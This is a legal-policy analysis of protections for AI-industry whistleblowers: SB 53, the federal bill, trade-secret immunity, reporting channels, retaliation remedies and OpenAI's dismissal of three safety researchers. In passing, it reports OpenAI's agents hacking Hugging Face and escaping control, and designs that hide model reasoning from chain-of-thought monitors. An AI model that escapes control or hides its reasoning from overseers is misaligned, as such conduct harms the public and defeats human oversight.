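Even a confidential report might expose an employee to a lawsuit. A model's test results can be trade secrets, and an employer can sue someone who discloses such secrets without permission. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers a defence, which appears in section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. An individual has immunity under federal and state trade secret law if she makes the disclosure:

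- in confidence, to a federal, state or local official or to an attorney; and
- "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

A whistleblower may also include a trade secret in a court filing if she files it under seal. If her employer retaliates against her for reporting a suspected violation, she can use the secret in her lawsuit on similar terms. The U.S. Code requires employers to mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, so many employees have already signed a document that describes it. The immunity covers any individual, including the contractors and outside evaluators whom SB 53 leaves out.

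The trade secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, while SB 53 and the federal bill also protect reports of some dangers that break no law. Suppose two covered employees each give the Attorney General the same confidential test record. The first believes the company lied about the test in its transparency report, so she is reporting a suspected violation and has immunity. The second believes the company described the test accurately and then released a dangerous model, which may be legal. SB 53 protects him from dismissal, but the immunity may not protect him from a lawsuit.

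He could reply that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, which SB 53 forbids. That argument might work against a claim under California law, but a state statute cannot by itself take away a company's federal claim. The company might recover little money if the Attorney General kept the secret, but the cost of defending the case could still deter him from reporting.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act might not solve this problem. The Senate text protects an employee from punishment for "any lawful act" of reporting. A company could argue that disclosing a trade secret outside the immunity is unlawful, so the bill does not protect the report. A court might well reject this argument, since the bill plainly aims to protect reports of danger. Congress could settle the matter by extending the immunity to any report that a whistleblower statute protects.

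Until then, an employee can reduce the risk by asking a lawyer whether the danger also involves a suspected violation, or by reporting the danger without disclosing the trade secret.

### How intelligence staff reach Congress

Employees of American intelligence agencies face a harder version of the same problem, because their evidence is often classified and most officials are not allowed to read it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 created a way for them to report to the House and Senate intelligence committees, whose members and cleared staff can read classified material in secure rooms.

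Under the 1998 procedure, an employee with an "urgent concern" reports it to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

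The federal AI bill lets an employee report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, which makes it easier to find someone who will listen. But most members have no staff who could assess a biological test result, and a congressional office may not have a safe place to store one. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in congressional proceedings, so a company would have little recourse if a member read its secrets into the record.

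The intelligence route limits the number of readers, but it gives the agency's leadership a chance to obstruct a complaint. In 2019 the inspector general found that a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine was credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to the committees within the seven days. Congress received it only after a public dispute.

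An AI law could likewise send sensitive evidence to readers equipped to protect it, without letting the company or an agency head block the report. An employee could describe her concern in general terms to any member of Congress, then give the technical evidence only to a designated committee with suitable staff and secure storage. The bill does not require this, but a careful employee could do so voluntarily.

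### If the recipient is hacked or leaks

Secure storage matters because government offices lose control of confidential information too. In June 2022, California's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 applicants for concealed-carry permits. In August 2025, the federal judiciary acknowledged sophisticated attacks on its electronic filing system, which holds sealed documents, so a trade secret filed under seal may still be exposed to hackers.

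A collection of AI whistleblower reports would be an attractive target for theft. A single file might contain instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, a description of how a company protects its weights, and the name of the employee who made the report. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to steal this information from a state agency than from the company.

Officials who receive a report may also leak it to a journalist, because they think the public should know or because it embarrasses a political opponent. Each office that receives a copy adds people who could do this. Encryption does little to prevent it, since the leaker has permission to read the report.

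These risks do not justify keeping regulators uninformed. Officials can examine dangerous material at the company's premises, or on a computer with no network connection, and keep only their conclusions. An employee can also protect the material by leaving it out of her first report.

### A report with as little detail as possible

Suppose the company's published framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can correct mistakes in a certain class of dangerous laboratory procedures. The model crossed that threshold in the engineer's unplanned test but not in the official tests. Her first report to the Attorney General needs to establish four facts but can leave out most of the evidence behind them.

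| What the regulator needs | What she can include | What she can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The test exists | The name of the model and the place where the company keeps the record | The prompts and the model's answers |
| Its date | When she ran the test and when her managers learned of the result | Her other work on the model |
| The threshold crossed | The relevant section of the published framework | The laboratory procedure and the mistake in it |
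| The decision taken | That managers called the result a fluke and released the model | How the model's safeguards work and how to defeat them |

She could fit all this into a short message:

> On 3 March, the company's new model crossed the biological-risk threshold in section 4 of the company's published framework during an unplanned test. The model's help could let someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. Managers saw the result on 4 March, decided it was a fluke, and left it out of the transparency report. The company released the model on 10 March. The test record is in the company's evaluation database under 3 March.

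A terrorist who stole this message would learn that the model might be useful to him, which carries some risk, but he would not learn how to use it. A rival would learn nothing about how the company trained or tested the model. The official would still know which document to ask for. The incident reports that SB 53 requires from companies are similarly short.

The sentence about the weapon is there because SB 53 protects a report of danger only if the employee reasonably believes that her information "discloses" a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If she wrote only that a worrying test existed, the company might argue that she had not disclosed such a danger. She can explain how the harm could happen and how large it could be without giving the technical details.

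Some facts that a regulator needs could also identify the employee who reported them. If only three people knew about the test on 3 March, the exact date would greatly narrow the search for the source. She could give only the month, though that would make the record harder to find, or she could ask the official not to mention the date when he contacts the company.

The official would then have to obtain the evidence. State attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands, subpoena documents and compel testimony, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI* reported that several of them subpoenaed the company's internal documents in June 2026, on matters including user data and the safety of minors. If a company hands over the test record under subpoena, the engineer has not disclosed it herself,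 which largely avoids the gap in the trade secret immunity. The company's lawyers can also negotiate who will read the record.

An official with many complaints to read may set aside a short report that comes without evidence. This is a good reason for an agency to have a technical specialist who can recognise a serious claim from a few facts and ask sensible questions. The engineer could offer to show the specialist the prompts under secure conditions.

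### What California's officials can do

The Attorney General can sue over a misleading transparency report, but the Institute found that he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. It also found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks, so he might have nobody to refer the matter to.

SB 53 therefore protects covered employees who tell the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, even though he may be unable to stop it. He could not order the company to withdraw the model merely because it was dangerous. But he could ask the company for an explanation, and a company that knew he was watching might repeat the test. He could also send a summary to legislators, who could hold a hearing or change the law.

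Cal OES has even less power over companies. It must review the incident reports that developers submit and may review those from the public, but according to the Institute it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It has mostly handled emergencies such as fires and earthquakes, where the danger is usually visible. Judging whether a model's performance on a biology test is alarming requires different skills. The Institute recommends that both offices gain specialist expertise and work closely together.

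From January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the reports he has reviewed from covered employees. He must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The Attorney General's anonymised report could show whether employees use the channel and what kinds of danger they describe. But there are few frontier developers, so even a general description of an unusual incident might identify the company or the employee. In a year with only three reports from employees, he might be able to publish little more than the number. Legislators would learn more if he also stated how many reports led to an investigation, how many he passed to another agency, and how many he closed because he had no power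 to act.

### New York's portal and its new offices

On 17 September 2026, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct, according to Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. The alert invited a new group of people to use a whistleblower portal that her office had launched on 2 October 2019, as Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019) recorded. Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* instead described the alert as the opening of an AI whistleblower website.

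The portal protects a sender's identity better than a telephone call or an ordinary email. Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal* explains that users must install Tor, software that hides an internet user's location. After filing a complaint, a user receives a code and can exchange messages with the office without giving a name. This suits a report with little detail, because officials can ask for more evidence when they are ready to handle it. But Tor does not protect a report's contents once they reach the office, and it can't stop an employer from working out who knew the facts.

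The alert may also give some employees too much confidence. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law generally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer before she goes to a public body. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety and a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence. An employee who uses the portal first and does not fit an exception could lose her protection. SB 53 also does not protect a covered employee in San Francisco when she tells New York's Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, because that office is not among the recipients it lists for such reports.

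James can already use several laws against AI companies. Mondaq lists New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which concerns hacking. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act's rules on safety disclosures and incident reports.

On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations throughout her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, but it was still hiring lawyers later that month, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

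A separate body, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will receive the companies' own reports. Developers must tell it about critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to it. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that DIGIT had just made its first full-time hire, although staff from the state's Department of Financial Services were already working on the law.

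DIGIT belongs to that department and can make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It could use this power to specify what companies' reports must contain, which would make omissions easier to spot. It will also publish an annual summary of the incident reports, with its observations on the safety of frontier models. New York may therefore be better equipped than California to use an employee's information, but nobody can judge its performance until the law takes effect and the new staff arrive.

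### The European AI Office's tool

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Insiders can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office through a secure inbox.

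The tool is for reporting breaches of law, but this restriction matters less in Europe than it would in California. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that finds a serious danger and does nothing about it may be breaking the law. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. An insider's report therefore goes to an office that can act on the danger as well as on a false statement about it.

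Under the EU's whistleblower directive, the authority that receives a report generally may not reveal the whistleblower's identity to anyone beyond its authorised staff unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. SB 53 has no comparable rule.

An engineer in San Francisco could send a message through the European tool, but at considerable risk. SB 53 does not list foreign authorities as recipients, and European law would do little to stop a Californian employer from dismissing her. The tool is more useful to staff in the same companies' European offices, who may know about the same models.

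### The press as a last resort

If an authority cannot or does not act, an employee may want to tell the public. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects public disclosure. The right-to-warn letter asked companies to allow it, and Gitau and colleagues propose that the federal bill protect it as a last resort.

Some see public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while insiders could still warn people quickly of a danger. The limits on California's Attorney General strengthen the case for allowing public disclosure as a last resort, because an employee may follow the statute exactly and find that the official who receives her report has no power to act on it.

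US law already protects some public employees who disclose information directly to the public, so Gitau and colleagues overstate the case when they call such disclosure unprecedented in the United States. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cancel missions that required overnight stays. The EU's directive also protects private-sector employees who disclose publicly, under conditions much like those that Gitau and colleagues propose.

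The case against protecting public disclosure is that publication is irreversible and reaches everyone, including attackers. An official can check a claim before acting on it and drop it if the employee has misunderstood. A mistaken public claim might cause panic or damage a company that has done nothing wrong. Companies might also respond by telling fewer employees about dangerous results, which would leave fewer people able to report them to anyone. A journalist given the evidence may have worse security than a government agency and no legal duty to keep it secret.

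These objections apply mainly to technical details. A statute could protect an employee who publicly states that a test took place, when it took place, which published threshold its result crossed and what the company decided, without protecting the disclosure of instructions, prompts or security weaknesses. If the company denied her account, the public would have little way to tell who was right. She would be in a better position if she had already sent the same facts to the Attorney General, whose office could demand the test record and check them.

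## Proving retaliation, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

An employee can report a protected subject to a listed recipient and still lose her job. She then has to connect the dismissal to the report, which is difficult because employers rarely say they fired someone for giving a safety warning. Whistleblower statutes address this mainly through rules about who must prove what. Those rules would matter a great deal if the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 sued.

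### The contributing-factor test

A retaliation claim under SB 53 has two stages:

1. The employee must show that her protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. She needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that this is more likely than not.
2. The developer must then prove that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that this is highly probable.

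Suppose the engineer with the biological test result tells the Attorney General about it, and three weeks later her company dismisses her for poor performance. She passes the first stage if her report played some part in the decision, even if her work really had slipped and that was the main reason.

She would probably have to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the timing, her previously good reviews, or the company's failure to give its usual warnings. She would also have to show that someone involved in the decision knew or suspected that she had made the report. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but it also makes that knowledge harder to prove, because a company that works out who sent a report and dismisses her can deny that it knew.

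At the second stage, the company must show that it would have dismissed the engineer even without her report, which is harder than showing that it was entitled to dismiss her. Suppose it discovers that she copied the test record to her own laptop. A written rule against copying would justify some discipline, but it would not prove that the company would have dismissed her. The company's case would be much stronger if it had dismissed other people for similar copying and had begun its investigation before it learned of her report. If it had only warned her colleagues for the same thing, its defence would probably fail.

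The company could win even if she had not leaked documents, provided it sincerely believed that she had and would have dismissed anyone it suspected of doing so. A trial may therefore end without establishing whether the accusation was true.

California's general whistleblower law uses the same two stages. The federal bill would too, according to a summary by Congress Docket, because it adopts the burdens of proof in a statute that protects aviation workers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, uses the same burdens. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee suing under that act does not have to prove that the employer meant to punish them. Courts would probably read the AI bill the same way.

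### Complaints and lawsuits

A covered employee in California can go straight to court. While the case continues, she can ask for a temporary order that might give her back her job. She needs to show reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order stays in force if the developer appeals.

Under the U.S. Senate bill, she would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay by acting in bad faith, she could sue in federal district court.

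The Labor Department already handles retaliation complaints under many other statutes, through its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA (2025) set out the procedure for people who report money laundering, and complaints about AI would probably follow much the same steps:

1. OSHA investigates the complaint and decides whether it has merit.
2. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge, who hears the case afresh.
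3. The department's Administrative Review Board can review the judge's decision.
4. A court can review the department's final decision.

These steps can take years, so the right to move the case to a district court after 180 days is valuable. After the investigation and before any hearing, the department can also order an employer to reinstate a worker, although federal courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such an order. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to add temporary court orders like California's.

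A worker can't sue under the bill unless she has first complained to the Labor Department, and the aviation procedure normally gives her only 90 days to do that, so some workers could miss their chance to sue. The more generous limit that Gitau and colleagues describe applies to the lawsuit itself. It is six years from the retaliation, or three years from the discovery of the important facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten. Congress could fix the problem by writing a longer deadline for the complaint into the bill.

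### What a successful worker recovers

| Remedy | California's general law | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the job | A court can order it | A court can order it | Reinstatement with seniority |
| Lost pay | Damages | Not specified | Double back pay with interest |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee | None of its own | None |
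| Legal fees | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |

SB 53's employee section provides for legal fees and injunctions but does not list the damages a court may award. It leaves other remedies in place, so a dismissed employee would usually add claims under other laws. If she had reported a violation, she could bring a claim under section 1102.5, which carries the $10,000 penalty. She might also claim wrongful dismissal in breach of public policy, for which California courts can award lost earnings, compensation for distress and, in the worst cases, punitive damages.

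An employee who reported a danger that broke no law might not be able to claim the $10,000. The Attorney General can seek a much larger penalty under SB 53, but for breaches of the developer's duties to publish and report, not for retaliation.

Equity complicates the calculation of lost pay, because a dismissed employee loses the equity that would have vested if she had stayed. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets her recover vested equity and count unvested equity towards her back pay or other damages. But the law is unsettled. Some courts have treated the value of unvested equity as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options are not "wages".

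They propose naming equity and "equity-like compensation" in the clause on double back pay. This would settle whether a court should count such compensation, but not how much it is worth. A private company's shares have no daily market price, and their value may change greatly between the dismissal and the judgment, so the bill would also need to specify a valuation date.

### The cost of a year without work

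The numbers below are invented to show why equity matters, but their total is close to the median pay for engineers at Anthropic. Gitau and colleagues put that median at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported pay, and equity at 44–57% of it.

Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $260,000 a year and vests $300,000 in equity each year. Her company dismisses her for reporting a violation, and she is out of work for a year before she finds an equally good job. She has lost $560,000.

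| What she recovers | Amount | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| California's penalty alone | $10,000 | 2% |
| California's penalty and her lost salary | $270,000 | 48% |
| California's penalty, salary and equity | $570,000 | 102% |
| Federal bill, double salary only | $520,000 | 93% |
| Federal bill, double salary and equity | $1,120,000 | 200% |

The table leaves out interest, legal fees and compensation for distress. It also assumes that she wins.

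Doubling her salary almost makes up for the missing equity in this example, but it would not if the company had grown quickly. If its shares had risen fivefold since the grant, the year's equity would be worth $1.5 million and her total loss would be $1.76 million, of which double salary would cover only 30%. Gitau and colleagues estimate that a remedy without equity might cover 20–30% of the harm, which seems realistic for an employee in this position but too low for many others.

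Even the largest award in the table, $1.12 million, would cost a leading developer very little. Gitau and colleagues mention a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, and the award is less than 0.02% of that. It might reassure the employee but do little to deter the company.

### Proposed penalties and presumptions

Gitau and colleagues therefore also propose letting the Labor Department fine an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, about 45 times the largest award in the example.

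A board would notice a fine of this size, but the bill covers almost every employer, not just AI developers. A hospital group could be fined 1% of its revenue because one manager dismissed a technician who had complained about a diagnostic system. The department could set a lower fine, since 1% is the maximum, but employers would not know the amount in advance. Companies might also become reluctant to dismiss people who had mishandled dangerous information.

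A company fined by the Labor Department after the department's own hearing would probably also argue that it had a constitutional right to a jury. The Supreme Court accepted that argument in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), holding that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the department to seek the fine in court.

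Under the proposals, individuals who knowingly and wilfully retaliate could also face up to one year in prison, or up to five if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues expect few prosecutions and rely on deterrence. The threat might deter an executive who was considering a clearly retaliatory dismissal, but it could also frighten managers out of acting in doubtful cases, including some where dismissal would be justified.

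Another amendment would create a presumption of retaliation if an employer acted against someone within 90 days of her report. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence. California already has a 90-day presumption for reports of violations under section 1102.5, created by a 2023 law, SB 497. That presumption may not cover reports of dangers under SB 53, because SB 497 refers to Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, and SB 53's employee section is in a new Chapter 5.1.

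The usual objection to the presumption is that an employee who expects to lose her job could file a report to make herself harder to dismiss. The presumption would help her only if the report met the statute's other conditions, and the employer could answer with records showing it had planned the dismissal before she filed it. A company could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day. In many cases, the presumption might add little, because an employee can already use suspicious timing to pass the first stage.

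The proposed wording also has a drafting problem. The presumption applies when an employer takes an action "prohibited under subsection (a)", but that subsection prohibits only actions the employer takes because of a report. Under a literal reading, the employee would have to prove retaliation before a court could presume it. Courts would probably avoid this pointless reading, but replacing "prohibited" with "described" would remove the doubt.

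Visa protection would make a bigger difference to the people it covers. Many AI researchers are foreigners whose right to live in the United States depends on their employer. After a dismissal, a worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. She could therefore have to leave the country four months before the federal bill would let her go to court.

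The amendment would treat withdrawing or not renewing a visa petition as retaliation if the employer did it in response to a report. If a worker made a credible case, the Department of Homeland Security would have to give her permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending.

Opponents could argue that this would encourage weak complaints from people who mainly want to stay in the country. The credibility requirement addresses this only partly, because immigration officials have little experience of judging disputes about AI safety. Employers also have to notify the government when an H-1B worker leaves, so officials would need to distinguish routine notices from retaliatory ones. The greatest difficulty may be political, because immigration divides Congress far more than whistleblowing does, and adding it to the bill could lose some Republican support.

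### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Developers can read this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Jasmine Wang, arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor the chain of thought.

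By the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times, Ryan Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

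By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it with Greenblatt.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

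On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

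OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as noted in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026).

### The two accounts

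The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI has commented on some of the reasons they say they heard.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact with a third party through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
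| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year before, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately | It had no problem with the access itself |

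Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information. Korbak described disappearing messages as a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. They reduce the damage if someone steals a phone, but they can make it impossible to check later what a person shared.

On 8 October, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and that the freedom to work with independent experts was "itself an essential safety mechanism". They urged OpenAI to let outside monitors into the company, as it had promised, and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. According to Scripps News, they also said that Balesni's contacts were part of his cross-company work on monitoring and that he had removed sensitive details from what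 he shared.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. Its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter had discussed. They denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns and said that OpenAI was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. The company later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

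OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing its evidence, since doing so could expose private messages or the designs it was trying to protect. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke a clear rule, and other employees are unsure what the rule is. Korbak told the *Journal* that companies need clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

Anthropic has moved in that direction. In its agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access", Anthropic tells employees to share information except in certain categories, such as model architectures. People could still argue about what counts as an architecture, but employees at least know which subjects to be careful with.

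### Reactions from Congress and California

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about OpenAI's dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who shared safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

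A company does not have to answer letters from individual members of Congress. A committee could issue a subpoena, but Democrats were in the minority in the House and so did not control its committees.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has more power. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

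The suit relies on the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it is unlikely to decide whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers lawfully. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office had invited anyone with relevant information to contact it. An employee who does so is much better protected than one who talks to METR, because the general whistleblower law protects people who give a government agency information about a suspected violation.

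None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI or filed a retaliation complaint. They have time to do so, since California generally allows three years for a claim based on a statute.

### Was METR a permitted recipient?

If the researchers sued, their contact with METR and Greenblatt would not be a protected disclosure under SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) summarises the Act as protecting disclosures to regulators or employers, and a third-party evaluator is neither. The researchers might argue that METR, by investigating on OpenAI's behalf, resembled a colleague with authority to do so. But SB 53 requires such a colleague to be a covered employee, and METR's staff do not work for OpenAI.

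California's general law and the federal bill have the same limitation. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to protect public disclosure might extend to outside researchers, but only in an emergency or when official channels had failed or seemed futile. It would be poorly suited to routine cooperation with an evaluator the company had invited in.

Evidence that OpenAI had authorised the contact would still help the researchers, because it would make OpenAI's stated reason less believable and strengthen the argument that the real reason was something else. The authorisation would not make the dismissals unlawful by itself, since at-will employment allows a company to dismiss someone for doing his job. For a retaliation claim to succeed, the real reason would have to be a protected disclosure, and the researchers' best candidates are the warnings they gave inside the company.

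### Were the internal warnings protected?

All three worked on AI safety, and Korbak helped investigate a serious loss of control, so they have a strong claim to be covered employees. SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, which probably includes Pachocki and the senior executive, and may include a board member. Posting the link where other colleagues could see it should not matter, as long as someone with authority also received it.

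It is more doubtful whether the subject of the warnings qualifies for protection, because they would have to concern either a breach of SB 53 or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The Act lists a model evading its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and the researchers could argue that this is more likely when nobody can read the model's reasoning. The Hugging Face attack had just shown that OpenAI's agents could escape, and OpenAI's staff had used chains of thought to investigate the attack. This made the danger much less speculative than it would have been a year earlier.

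OpenAI could answer that Balesni's proposal recommended a policy for the whole industry and did not disclose a specific danger from OpenAI's work. It could add that a design can be hard to monitor without being likely to hurt more than 50 people in one incident. The outcome would depend on what the warnings contained. A message that identified a particular model and explained how it could cause a disaster would have a much better chance than a general argument for readable reasoning.

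Korbak's warning that METR would not get enough access is harder to bring under the Act. Limiting an evaluator's access does not in itself breach SB 53. OpenAI could breach the law if it then misdescribed the evaluator's role in a transparency report, but an employee who complained before the company published anything would have no false statement to report.

That summer, Wang signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. Neither statute protects signing a public letter, so her claim would have to rest on concerns she raised with managers.

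If the federal bill were already law, it would help the researchers more, because it sets no minimum number of victims. But it protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to respond appropriately. OpenAI's statement lists its publications on monitoring, its open-source tests and the technical document it released with Astra, all of which the company could offer as evidence of an appropriate response.

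### Proving the reason for the dismissals

If a court accepted at least one warning as protected, the researchers would have to show that it contributed to OpenAI's decision to dismiss them. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for his concerns about monitoring. Senior people knew about the warnings, and the dismissals came within a few months of them. OpenAI's failure to explain the dismissals in writing might also make a judge suspicious.

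OpenAI would reply that the article about Astra gave it a reason to investigate, regardless of the researchers' views on safety. It could also point to its statement that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day.

How OpenAI treated other employees could be important evidence. The researchers' case would be stronger if people who had never criticised the new designs also used Signal to talk to outsiders and kept their jobs. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had taken no action against others who criticised the designs just as openly.

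At the second stage, OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed each of them anyway. It would have to identify the rules, the breaches and how it had treated similar cases, and could no longer rely on a general reference to sensitive information. The court could keep technical details under seal. The disappearing messages might make a leak difficult to prove, but OpenAI could argue that using them with an outsider was itself serious enough for dismissal.

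The three cases might also have different outcomes. Wang's alleged misconduct concerned email, so a court could accept OpenAI's explanation for her dismissal and reject it for the others, or the reverse.

### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what the company accused them of leaking. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. SB 53 did not exist then and would not have protected that disclosure.

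In January 2026, after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as evidence that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

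The contributing-factor test makes retaliation easier to prove than they suggest, but only for someone who has made a protected disclosure. Harm to many children in separate incidents would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the executive would probably have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break some other law. If she also showed that her objections contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone.

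## What whistleblowers have uncovered in other industries

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether its employee protections help uncover hidden dangers. Other industries have had whistleblower laws for decades, and economists have studied how those laws affect fraud and workplace injuries. The nuclear and aviation industries also have reporting systems designed to let people learn from a report without knowing who made it.

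### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous, such as suits that settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they read roughly 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's managers or board.

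| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
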